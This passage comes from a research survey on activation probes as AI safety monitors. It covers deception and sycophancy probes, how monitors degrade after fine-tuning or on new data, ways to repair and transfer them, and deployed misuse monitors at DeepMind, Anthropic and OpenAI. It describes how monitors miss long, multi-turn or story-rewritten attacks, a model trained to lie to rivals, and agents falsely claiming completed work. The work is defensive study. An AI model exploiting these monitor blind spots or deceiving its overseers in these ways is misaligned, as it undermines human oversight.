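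Probes for truth and sycophancy also had more similar directions in the base models, so further training seems to have moved them apart. The effect is less certain in other models. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with the stronger penalty. Ying and colleagues suggest that the effect might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't test this. It also doesn't show how well a frozen probe works after its model is updated, because each model had its own probes.

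### When the training data give a label two meanings

Some probes fail because two different labels agree on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival, so the prescribed answer matches the truth only for allies.

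Suppose a developer trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. Let t be +1 if the true bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and define a the same way for the prescribed answer. Suppose the activation has two entries, one proportional to t and the other to a, and the probe uses the difference of means. If a is twice as strong, the activation is (t, 2a), the probe's direction is (1, 2), and its score is t + 4a. If t is twice as strong, the score is 4t + a.

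| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer | Score if the answer is stronger | Score if the truth is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

The two probes give identical scores for allies, so testing them on more ally conversations couldn't tell them apart. For rivals, their AUROCs for the truth are 0 and 1. The prescribed answer for rivals is always the opposite of the truth, so any probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

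Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. The model answered with letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so a probe could not succeed by predicting a particular letter. At the last layer, a truth probe trained on ally conversations had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit, although a developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth.

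The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival cases. The comparison therefore shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the two labels. At earlier layers, the ally-trained probe also reached 1.000 on rivals. This would fit the example above if the prescribed answer becomes stronger near the output, where the model is about to give it.

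Retraining a probe for every new condition can create the same ambiguity. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions for deceiving rivals. Probes retrained on conversations with allies under each of 14 instructions had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly.

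Freezing a probe isn't always safer than retraining it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On one model, probes trained on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

The original game's prompt contains the bit, so the successful probes may have detected a stored copy of it. The queue version partly addresses this concern, because a probe trained there on both allies and rivals stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests it detected something the model had computed. However, Jayabahu could not train a model to lie reliably in this version. The mathematical argument holds for any pair of labels that agree in training, but the experiments don't show how often such agreement explains the failures of published deception probes.

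### Designs that transfer better

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on data in which the two labels disagree. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, applied a similar idea to detecting wrong answers. An ordinary probe for wrong answers can learn, for example, that long answers are often wrong. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether that word was correct. Each answer appeared equally often with the correct word and the incorrect one, so the probe could not rely on the answer's length or style.

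Probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets. The table gives AUROC first with the balanced labels, then with ordinary right-or-wrong labels.

| Model | TriviaQA (source) | HaluEval | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.759 / 0.769 | 0.745 / 0.654 | 0.653 / 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3b | 0.687 / 0.752 | 0.710 / 0.694 | 0.678 / 0.642 |
| Qwen-2.5-3b | 0.732 / 0.615 | 0.678 / 0.607 | 0.573 / 0.585 |

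Probes trained on the balanced labels did better in five of the six transfer tests. For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the ordinary labels did better on the source data and worse on the new data, as we would expect if they relied on shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also used activations from different tokens, which could explain part of the difference.

These probes were small neural networks. Bhandari and colleagues found that they did better than linear probes and concluded that a single direction misses some of the signal. The labels may have contributed to the difference, because whether the added word is appropriate depends on the combination of the word and the answer's correctness. A linear probe can detect that combination only if the model has already computed it, while a neural network can compute it from the two parts. An AUROC between 0.57 and 0.75 would still be too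 low for a monitor that has to act on individual answers.

Choosing which parts of the activation to use can also help. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other deception datasets. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 for probes trained on the target data. They then split the source activations into 100 principal components and had a language model describe each one from the examples that scored highest and lowest on it.

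The language model also rated how likely each component was to generalize. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, without using any target data. On deliberate underperformance, the score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662. The experiment covers one model and one source dataset, but it shows that descriptions of the components can contain useful information about transfer.

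### Frozen probes that kept their advantage

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports clearer success on a simple memory task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds 64 random tokens, and then asks which action word was paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't know the answer from its training. When models answered wrong, a probe could often still recover the right answer from the activations.

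The experiment used the probe to detect the model's errors. Each answer's score is the probe's confidence if the probe and the model agree, and minus that confidence if they disagree. Across 16 models, this score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, with an AUROC 0.079 higher on average.

They then froze the probes for six models and changed the nouns and action words, the type of distracting text, or the amount of it. The average advantage fell only slightly, from 0.120 on unchanged prompts to 0.100, and it was positive for every model under each of the three changes. Under two changes at once, five of the six models kept an advantage. The sixth, OLMoE-1B-7B, had the smallest advantage on unchanged prompts, at 0.018, and its advantage fell to −0.081 in one combination and −0.149 in the other.

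These results are relative to the model's confidence, which may itself become less reliable under a shift, so they don't show the frozen probes' absolute accuracy. A simpler measure based on the spread of the model's output probabilities was almost as good on unchanged prompts, but the researchers don't report how it did under the shifts. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers.

In a good test of reference, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list of pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detected only which action words were present, or which came last, would be right one time in eight. On average the probes were right about half the time, so they were at least partly tracking the pair being asked about.

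### Training with very few examples

A developer who wants to train a probe on varied examples of deception may have only a few. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared balanced training sets with sets that also contained hundreds or thousands of negative examples. For the five best probe types, the extra negatives raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on a test of honesty.

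Generating more positive examples with a language model also helped. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. With much larger increases, the probes got worse on average, possibly because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

The benefit of extra negatives did not clearly carry over to new data. When the researchers tested the email probes on spam text messages, the extra negatives raised the area under the curve by 0.012 but reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. With 50 to 150 positive examples, both measures got worse. The authors call the result inconclusive, so "reliable" in the paper's title applies to data like the training data. More negatives help a probe learn what ordinary emails look like, but a few positive examples may still share an accidental feature,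 as in the ally conversations.

### Monitoring robots and software agents

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested a probe with its own frozen normalization statistics on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera pictures and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, they covered part of each picture with a black rectangle, a low-level shift that reduced the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%.

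The researchers trained a probe to recognize the last 15 or 20 steps before a failure, and froze the means and standard deviations used to standardize its input. On failed episodes with the black rectangle, the probe's AUROC was 0.972. When they instead shifted the camera picture sideways or up and down, the same frozen probe's AUROC was 0.689. Changing the colours caused no failures, so they could not test the probe on that change.

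The stored means can't have caused this drop, because they only affect the probe's offset. Replacing the standard deviations could change the ranking by altering the relative weights of the entries, but Mahato and Ren did not try this. The 0.972 is probably too high an estimate for new episodes, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. This overestimate may account for part of the drop.

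Mahato and Ren also set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a run with normal pictures. The probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode on those same pictures. An episode has many steps, so a threshold that seems strict for one step can produce several false alarms per episode.

Software agents pose a similar problem because they also work through many steps. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran transcripts of Gemini agents through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used probes on its activations to find false claims about completed work. The AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe detected only 18.9% of the 37 transcripts that contained such claims. It detected 56.8% at a 2% threshold and all of them at 5%.

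## Experiments that update the model and keep the monitor

Most of the experiments below change the model while keeping the prompts the same, unlike most of the transfer tests above, which tested an unchanged model on new data.

### Changes without any update

Activations vary slightly even when the weights stay the same. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds a long list of numbers affects the total. That order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the computer processes together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this variation affects probes for spam and film-review sentiment. Khatri tested three models with four to eight billion parameters, varying the batch size and the number format.

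When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed, compared with 2.8% when they read the twentieth generated token. Nearly all of the changes at the twentieth token happened because rounding had led the model to choose a different word, after which the two runs continued with different text. Where the runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

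About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, and average AUROC moved by no more than 0.0005 at any position. This is a lower bound on the drift from a real update. It may underestimate the drift in safety monitors, because the tasks were fairly easy and a monitor with a strict threshold on harder prompts would probably be more sensitive.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

Duan tested two common kinds of update, quantization and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples. For fine-tuning, Duan used LoRA, which trains a small correction to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can apply this correction while the model runs or merge it into the weights. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantized model.

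There were four monitors, all linear probes on the last token of the prompt:

- **harmfulness:** whether a request is harmful
- **high stakes:** whether a situation is high-stakes, using artificial prompts built from templates
- **privacy:** whether the text contains personal information
- **refusal:** whether a request is really unsafe ("How can I kill a person?") or only sounds unsafe ("How can I kill a Python process?")

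Duan trained each monitor at six layers and on five random subsamples of the training data, then froze it. With twelve kinds of update, this gave 2,520 comparisons between the old model and an updated one. A large drop means a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more.

| Update | Comparisons | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
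| Other quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization rarely harmed the monitors, while fine-tuning often did. According to Duan, this is because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, and fine-tuning is not. LoRA gave almost the same results whether or not the correction was merged into the model's weights, so the damage came from the change in weights rather than from how the model was run.

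Other measurements of quantization mostly agree. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports that quantizing Llama-3.1-8B changed the separation between concepts by at most 4.4%. Bakker and Louizos found average AUROC losses of 0.002 to 0.003 on Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.023 to 0.036 on Qwen2.5-3B, mostly at one layer.

The frequency of large drops also varied by monitor, from 57% of comparisons for privacy to 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include quantization, so they understate the effect of fine-tuning. Only 16 large drops in the whole experiment came from quantization, so at least 82% of the privacy comparisons with a fine-tuned model had a large drop. For refusal, the rate among fine-tuned models was at most 12%.

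Privacy monitors may have done badly partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which could have changed the activations the monitors read. Duan also suggests that such a narrow concept may lie in directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. But training a behaviour doesn't always break the monitor for it, since fine-tuning on safety left the refusal monitor fairly stable.

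That stability may not hold for other training data. Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes on the same set of prompts that Duan used for the refusal monitor, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes' AUROC fell by between 0.048 and 0.098 on average. Duan's experiment also used one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. The 2,520 comparisons also have limited variety, because they reuse two small models and four datasets. Duan found that a statistical model using information available before the update could partly predict which monitors would fail. For kinds of update absent from its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a new language model, it improved the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67. A developer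 could use such predictions to decide which monitors to test first.

### The signal had mostly moved

In the 42 comparisons that included them, Duan's retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC the frozen probes had lost, so the information had mostly survived the updates. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a 98% recovery would bring the retrained probe to 0.898.

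A new probe could reach the same AUROC as the old one by using a different cue, so this recovery doesn't guarantee that the two probes track the same thing.

Suppose that in the old model, prompts with personal information have the activation (1, 0), other prompts have (−1, 0), and a probe uses the direction (1, 0). If an update rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the two groups move to (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe then gives both groups a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5, while a new probe with the direction (0, 1) separates them perfectly.

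A developer could also repair the old probe by rotating the new activations back by 90 degrees. The developer can find this rotation without labels by running the same prompts through both models and comparing the two activations for each prompt.

### Realigning the activations

Duan's repair works this way. For each model, update and layer, it uses a set of unlabelled prompts to fit a map A from the updated model's activations to the old model's. It then computes

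score = w · (A h′) + b,

where h′ is the updated model's activation and w and b are the old probe's weights and offset. The prompts used to fit A were separate from those used to test the monitor.

Duan tried this on 216 comparisons, 105 of which did not need repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Realignment succeeded in the other 111, so none of them needed new labels.

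Replacing A with a random rotation, as a control, made the monitors much worse. So did a second control, which fitted A after shuffling the pairs so that each new activation was matched with the old activation of a different prompt. The repair therefore depends on matching the two models' activations prompt by prompt.

The success criterion is lenient. A monitor that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The results were much better than this minimum. The privacy monitor scored 0.855 before the updates and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair, and the harmfulness monitor scored 0.951 before and between 0.954 and 0.958 after.

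However, these results cover only the ranking test. Shire and Kim found that false alarms can rise while AUROC hardly changes, so a developer would still have to check the threshold after realignment. Realignment also can't improve a probe's result on the reference test. The map estimates what the old model's activation would have been, so a probe that responded to capital letters before the update will respond to them again.

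The method also needs the old model, or at least its stored activations for a set of prompts. This is easy for a developer who plans ahead, but an outside auditor may have no access to either. Duan tested only small open models, and one of the four monitors used artificial prompts, so the perfect success rate may not hold for larger models or longer training.

### When a rotation does no harm

Larger changes to a model can leave a probe's ranking almost unchanged. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* studies four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had a chat successor and a reasoning successor trained on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek-R1. The probes distinguished unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, using the same prompts as Duan's refusal monitor.

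The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors, but the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

A rotation of this size can have little effect on a probe. Suppose the difference between the two averages is (1, 0) in the base model, and the probe uses that direction. If the difference turns by 30 degrees to (0.87, 0.5), the gap between the probe's average scores shrinks by 13%. If the scores are normally distributed and their spread stays the same, an AUROC of 0.93 would fall only to 0.90. If the difference instead grows to (1, 0.58), the angle is again 30 degrees, but the gap stays at 1 because the probe ignores the second entry.

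The measured results lay between these two cases. If the probes had lost separation only through the rotation, they would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the reasoning models, but they kept 88% to 98%. Directions for features unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor still works.

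The choice of layer may explain part of the contrast with Duan. Duan used the same six layers throughout, while this experiment selected layers where the two groups of prompts were easy to separate. Duan's refusal monitor was also the most stable of the four.

The probes' default threshold transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same prompts on the reasoning models.

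The type of training also seems to matter. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning shifted several concept directions and made the concepts harder to separate, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers largely preserved them. In *Capsule Lens* (2026), the plotted concept directions turned about 11 to 15 degrees over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Neither measurement directly shows how a frozen monitor would perform.

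### Describing activations by their angles

Another approach is to give the probe inputs that depend less on one model's coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the idea of describing an input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos applied it to monitors, using the angle between activations. For an input x and anchors a₁ to aₖ, the probe receives k numbers, and the number for anchor i is

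rᵢ(x) = arccos [ h(x) · h(aᵢ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aᵢ)‖) ].

In the main version, h is one vector that joins the activations from all the model's layers. A model therefore produces k numbers regardless of how many layers it has. In most experiments, k was 300 or 600.

If two models arrange the same inputs in the same shape but along different axes, the angles between their activations agree and a probe can move from one model to the other unchanged. Doubling the length of every activation also preserves the angles, but adding the same vector to every activation can change them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 90 degrees apart, but adding (3, 3) to both reduces the angle to about 16 degrees.

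Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replace the angle with

(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(aᵢ) − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of each model's own activations. This value stays the same under any added vector and any invertible linear change, because μ and Σ change in a way that cancels it. But it brings back the need to estimate a mean and a full covariance matrix, and those estimates can become outdated like the ones in concept whitening.

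In a test on product reviews, they applied classifiers trained on models for other languages to a French model. The classifiers had F1 scores of 67–69 out of 100 with cosine similarity and random anchors, and about 92 with the new method. A classifier trained on the French model scored 94. They also changed the choice of anchors, so the new formula may account for only part of the improvement.

### Moving a monitor to another model

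Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and applied them to others without using labels from the new model. They chose each source probe by its performance on other models for which they had labels. To compare tasks, they subtracted 0.5 from each AUROC, then divided the transferred probe's result by that of an angle-based probe trained on the target model. The average ratio was 91% for predicting the right answer to trivia questions, 85% for detecting unsafe responses and 88% for predicting whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct.

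Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations with the same number of dimensions, but ordinary safety probes trained on one model and tested on the other did no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.50. In four such tests, angle-based probes scored above 0.82 in three and 0.43 in the other.

Transfer also failed on GPT-OSS-20B, where transferred probes for maths had an AUROC of 0.52, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. On one set of trivia questions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B was close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. In both cases the activations contained the information, but its arrangement relative to the anchors differed between models. Transfer tended to be worse for models that were bad at the task.

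### Angles after an update

Bakker and Louizos also froze angle-based probes before the fine-tuning on refusals. The table gives the range of average changes in AUROC across four fine-tuning setups. Results for the ordinary probes and in the last column are averages over six separate layers, while the probes in the middle column use those layers joined into one vector.

| Model | Ordinary probes | Angles, six layers joined | Angles, separate layers |
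| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.098 to −0.080 | −0.042 to −0.033 | −0.074 to −0.040 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.081 to −0.048 | −0.012 to −0.001 | −0.130 to −0.065 |

Probes that joined the layers and used angles had much smaller losses than ordinary probes. But on the 7B model, probes that used angles at separate layers usually did worse than ordinary probes, so angles alone don't explain the improvement. The comparison has no ordinary probe that reads all six layers together, which would show how much of the improvement comes from using more layers.

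These results used anchor activations recorded from the old model. If the update had only rotated every activation, running the anchors through the updated model would have restored the old angles exactly. When Bakker and Louizos tried this, the joined version still lost up to 0.065, and in several setups it did worse than with the old anchors. So these updates did more than rotate the activations, and the smaller losses in the table must have another cause.

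### Angles on a new dataset

Researchers can test the same probes on a low-level or concept-level shift by keeping the model fixed and changing the data. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether it would be correct. They then tested the probes on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The angle-based probes had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for ordinary ones. The angle-based probes were also better on MATH, at 0.818 against 0.779, so about a third of the gap existed before the shift.

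Angle-based probes also did better in every transfer between trivia datasets. In safety monitoring they did no better on average, with an AUROC of 0.779 compared with 0.783 for ordinary probes. The anchors come from the source data, and Bakker and Louizos found that real conversations lay further from the anchors than the curated prompts did, so the angles may give little information about unfamiliar inputs.

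When both the model and the dataset changed, the probes scored 0.705 on GSM8K. For safety, they scored 0.796 when moved from real conversations to curated prompts, but only 0.651 when moved from curated prompts to real conversations, the direction a developer is more likely to need.

### One rotation for the whole model

*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that if two models give roughly the same dot products between inputs, a rotation can bring their vectors close together. A developer could therefore look for one rotation between the models and keep the ordinary probe.

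Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, aligned the activations of all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. For each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, subtracted each model's mean activation, and found the rotation that best matched the two sets. With this rotation, logistic regression probes had a median AUROC of 0.820 across four tasks, compared with 0.712 for their implementation of Bakker and Louizos's method. Difference-of-means probes scored about 0.88.

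More flexible maps matched the sentences better but transferred the probes less well. Adding whitening, for example, raised the average cosine similarity between matched activations from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowered the median AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85. Alpman and Altun's explanation is clearest for ridge regression, which can stretch and shrink directions as well as rotate them. To predict the sentences well, it strongly shrinks directions in which they hardly vary, and a probe may rely on some of those directions. For the same reason, a close match between old and new activations doesn't show that the monitor works after Duan's repair.

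Thresholds depended more on the data than on the model. Alpman and Altun set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from one dataset and applied it to safe prompts from another. The transferred probes flagged 31% of them, and probes trained on the target model flagged 27%. When the threshold was set on harmless prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, the false alarm rate was close to 5%, and the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for probes trained on the target model.

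The problem is harder when the label describes the model's own behaviour. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The AUROC of difference-of-means probes fell from 0.78 on the original model to 0.71 on another. On one subset of prompts, nearly all of the drop occurred because the two models gave in to the user on different prompts. An update that makes a model less sycophantic can have the same effect, because the old labels are wrong for the new model and realigning the activations cannot correct them.

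Transferring a probe may also save less work than it seems. Alpman and Altun compared it with training a new probe on a few labelled examples from the target model. The new probe matched the transferred one with four or fewer examples on unsafe prompts, about 20 on two other tasks, and 57 on maths problems. They recommend retraining whenever the original labelled texts are still available.

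## Developers' reports on monitors for deployed models

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini had to work on inputs that differed from their training data in several ways at once. Kramár and colleagues wanted a cheap way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to distinguish from many harmless ones, such as a student asking how a famous breach worked or a programmer asking for a review of insecure code. Having an equally capable language model check every prompt could double the cost, whereas a probe reuses activations that Gemini has already computed.

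### Training on short prompts, testing on long ones

Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short prompts, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds on other short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on nine datasets, which included long prompts, multi-turn conversations and disguised attacks.

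They also made the ordinary prompts differ between stages. The training traffic came from one Google product and the traffic for the other stages came from another. The harmless prompts used to set thresholds were unrelated to coding, while those in the test were all about coding.

Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of training because of the cost. Gemini accepts about a million tokens. If each token's activation has 5,000 entries of two bytes each, the activations for a prompt of that length take up 10 gigabytes. The activations for the full set of prompts didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, and training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much. They made long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

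### How a long prompt hides a short attack

A probe scores each token, then combines the scores into one number for the prompt, most simply by averaging them. Suppose a monitor flags prompts that average above 0, and one token in an attack scores 20 while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 10 tokens the average is 1.1, so the monitor flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens the average is −0.998, so the monitor misses it. The linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

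An attention probe computes a weighted average instead:

score = Σ exp(aⱼ) sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ),

where sⱼ is the score of token j and aⱼ determines its weight. If aⱼ is 5 for the attack token and 0 for the others, the attack token counts 148 times as much as any other. The prompt then scores 18.8 with 10 tokens, but still only −0.69 with 10,000. In this example the monitor stops working at about 3,000 tokens.

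In Kramár and colleagues' main results, the attention probe flagged 0.0% of the long harmless prompts and missed 87.9% of the long attacks, as we would expect from dilution. These results contradict their statement that this kind of attention triggers too often on long text.

### Maximums and rolling windows

Their first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with the highest token score under each of several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the results. The attack token then counts fully in a prompt of any length. But a long harmless prompt has more chances to contain a high-scoring token. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, the monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless prompts with 10 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts.

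The design they selected takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each window of ten neighbouring tokens, then uses the highest average. If the weights were equal, the window around the attack token would score 1.1 however long the prompt was. A harmless token that scores 5 would set off the alarm under a plain maximum, but not here, because its window would average only −0.4.

The table gives error rates for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts itself. The rewritten attacks are requests that another Gemini model worked into a story.

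| Monitor | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Trained with attention, used with maximum | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
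| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The rolling-window probe did almost as well on long prompts as the attention probe trained on them, but it missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and more than two fifths of the rewritten ones. The probe in the fourth row has very few misses, but only because it flags so much, including 70.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

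Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable design and varied training data. The evidence that design matters is stronger, because their main comparison varies the training data for only one type of probe.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search produced maximum-based designs without any prior information about them. The best one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts, although the search had used feedback from some long prompts.

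Kramár and colleagues' overall score is a weighted average of the error rates. It was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 2.64% for rolling windows. By our calculation, these scores use a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the 5 that the paper states. With a weight of 5, they would be about 3.1%, 3.9% and 4.2%, and the order would not change. The researchers write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to evade the monitor.

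### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A two-stage monitor uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. In DeepMind's version, the probe decides alone if its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and prompts with scores in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It cost about one fiftieth as much as sending every prompt to Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that the probe passed on 8% of prompts in their main comparison, but give a figure of about 3% in an appendix.

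The second stage can help even when it is less accurate than the probe. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) averaged a probe's prediction with a language model's on the most uncertain cases. Even a small model that was less accurate than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two make different mistakes.

But a second stage can't correct errors on prompts it never receives. In the averaging example, the long attack scores −0.998 and a prompt with no attack scores −1. A band wide enough to include the attack would also send nearly all harmless prompts to the second stage. The probe therefore has to handle long inputs reasonably well before a second stage can help with them.

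### Measurements on live traffic

All these error rates come from offline tests designed to resemble production. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini, but they give no error rates from deployment.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor for Claude Sonnet 4.5, meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations as the model writes and smooths its scores over recent tokens, so a long harmless beginning doesn't dilute a harmful passage. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

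From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the developers ran this system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that would mean about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

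Cunningham and colleagues used people hired to attack the system and recordings of earlier attacks to estimate how many harmful exchanges the system missed, which the shadow run didn't measure. They cut the recordings to 20,000 tokens, so these tests don't cover the lengths at which DeepMind's simpler probes failed.

They also report refusal rates for two earlier systems that used text classifiers instead of probes. Both systems' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the refusal rates were both lower, at 0.073% and 0.038%.

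Misses are harder to measure on live traffic because someone has to check conversations that the monitor did not flag. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, finding 100 harmful ones in a random sample would mean checking about ten million conversations. Of the reports from DeepMind, Anthropic and Reflection AI, only Anthropic's gives rates from live traffic, and those do not include a miss rate.

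Developers can examine their own staff's use more closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which could reveal what the probes missed if the audits include unflagged conversations.

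### Recorded conversations from deployment

Tests on recorded traffic fall between invented test data and live measurement. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. More than half of the probe's 52,387 training conversations came from deployment. The rest came from vendors or an automated system that tries to get a model to do harmful things.

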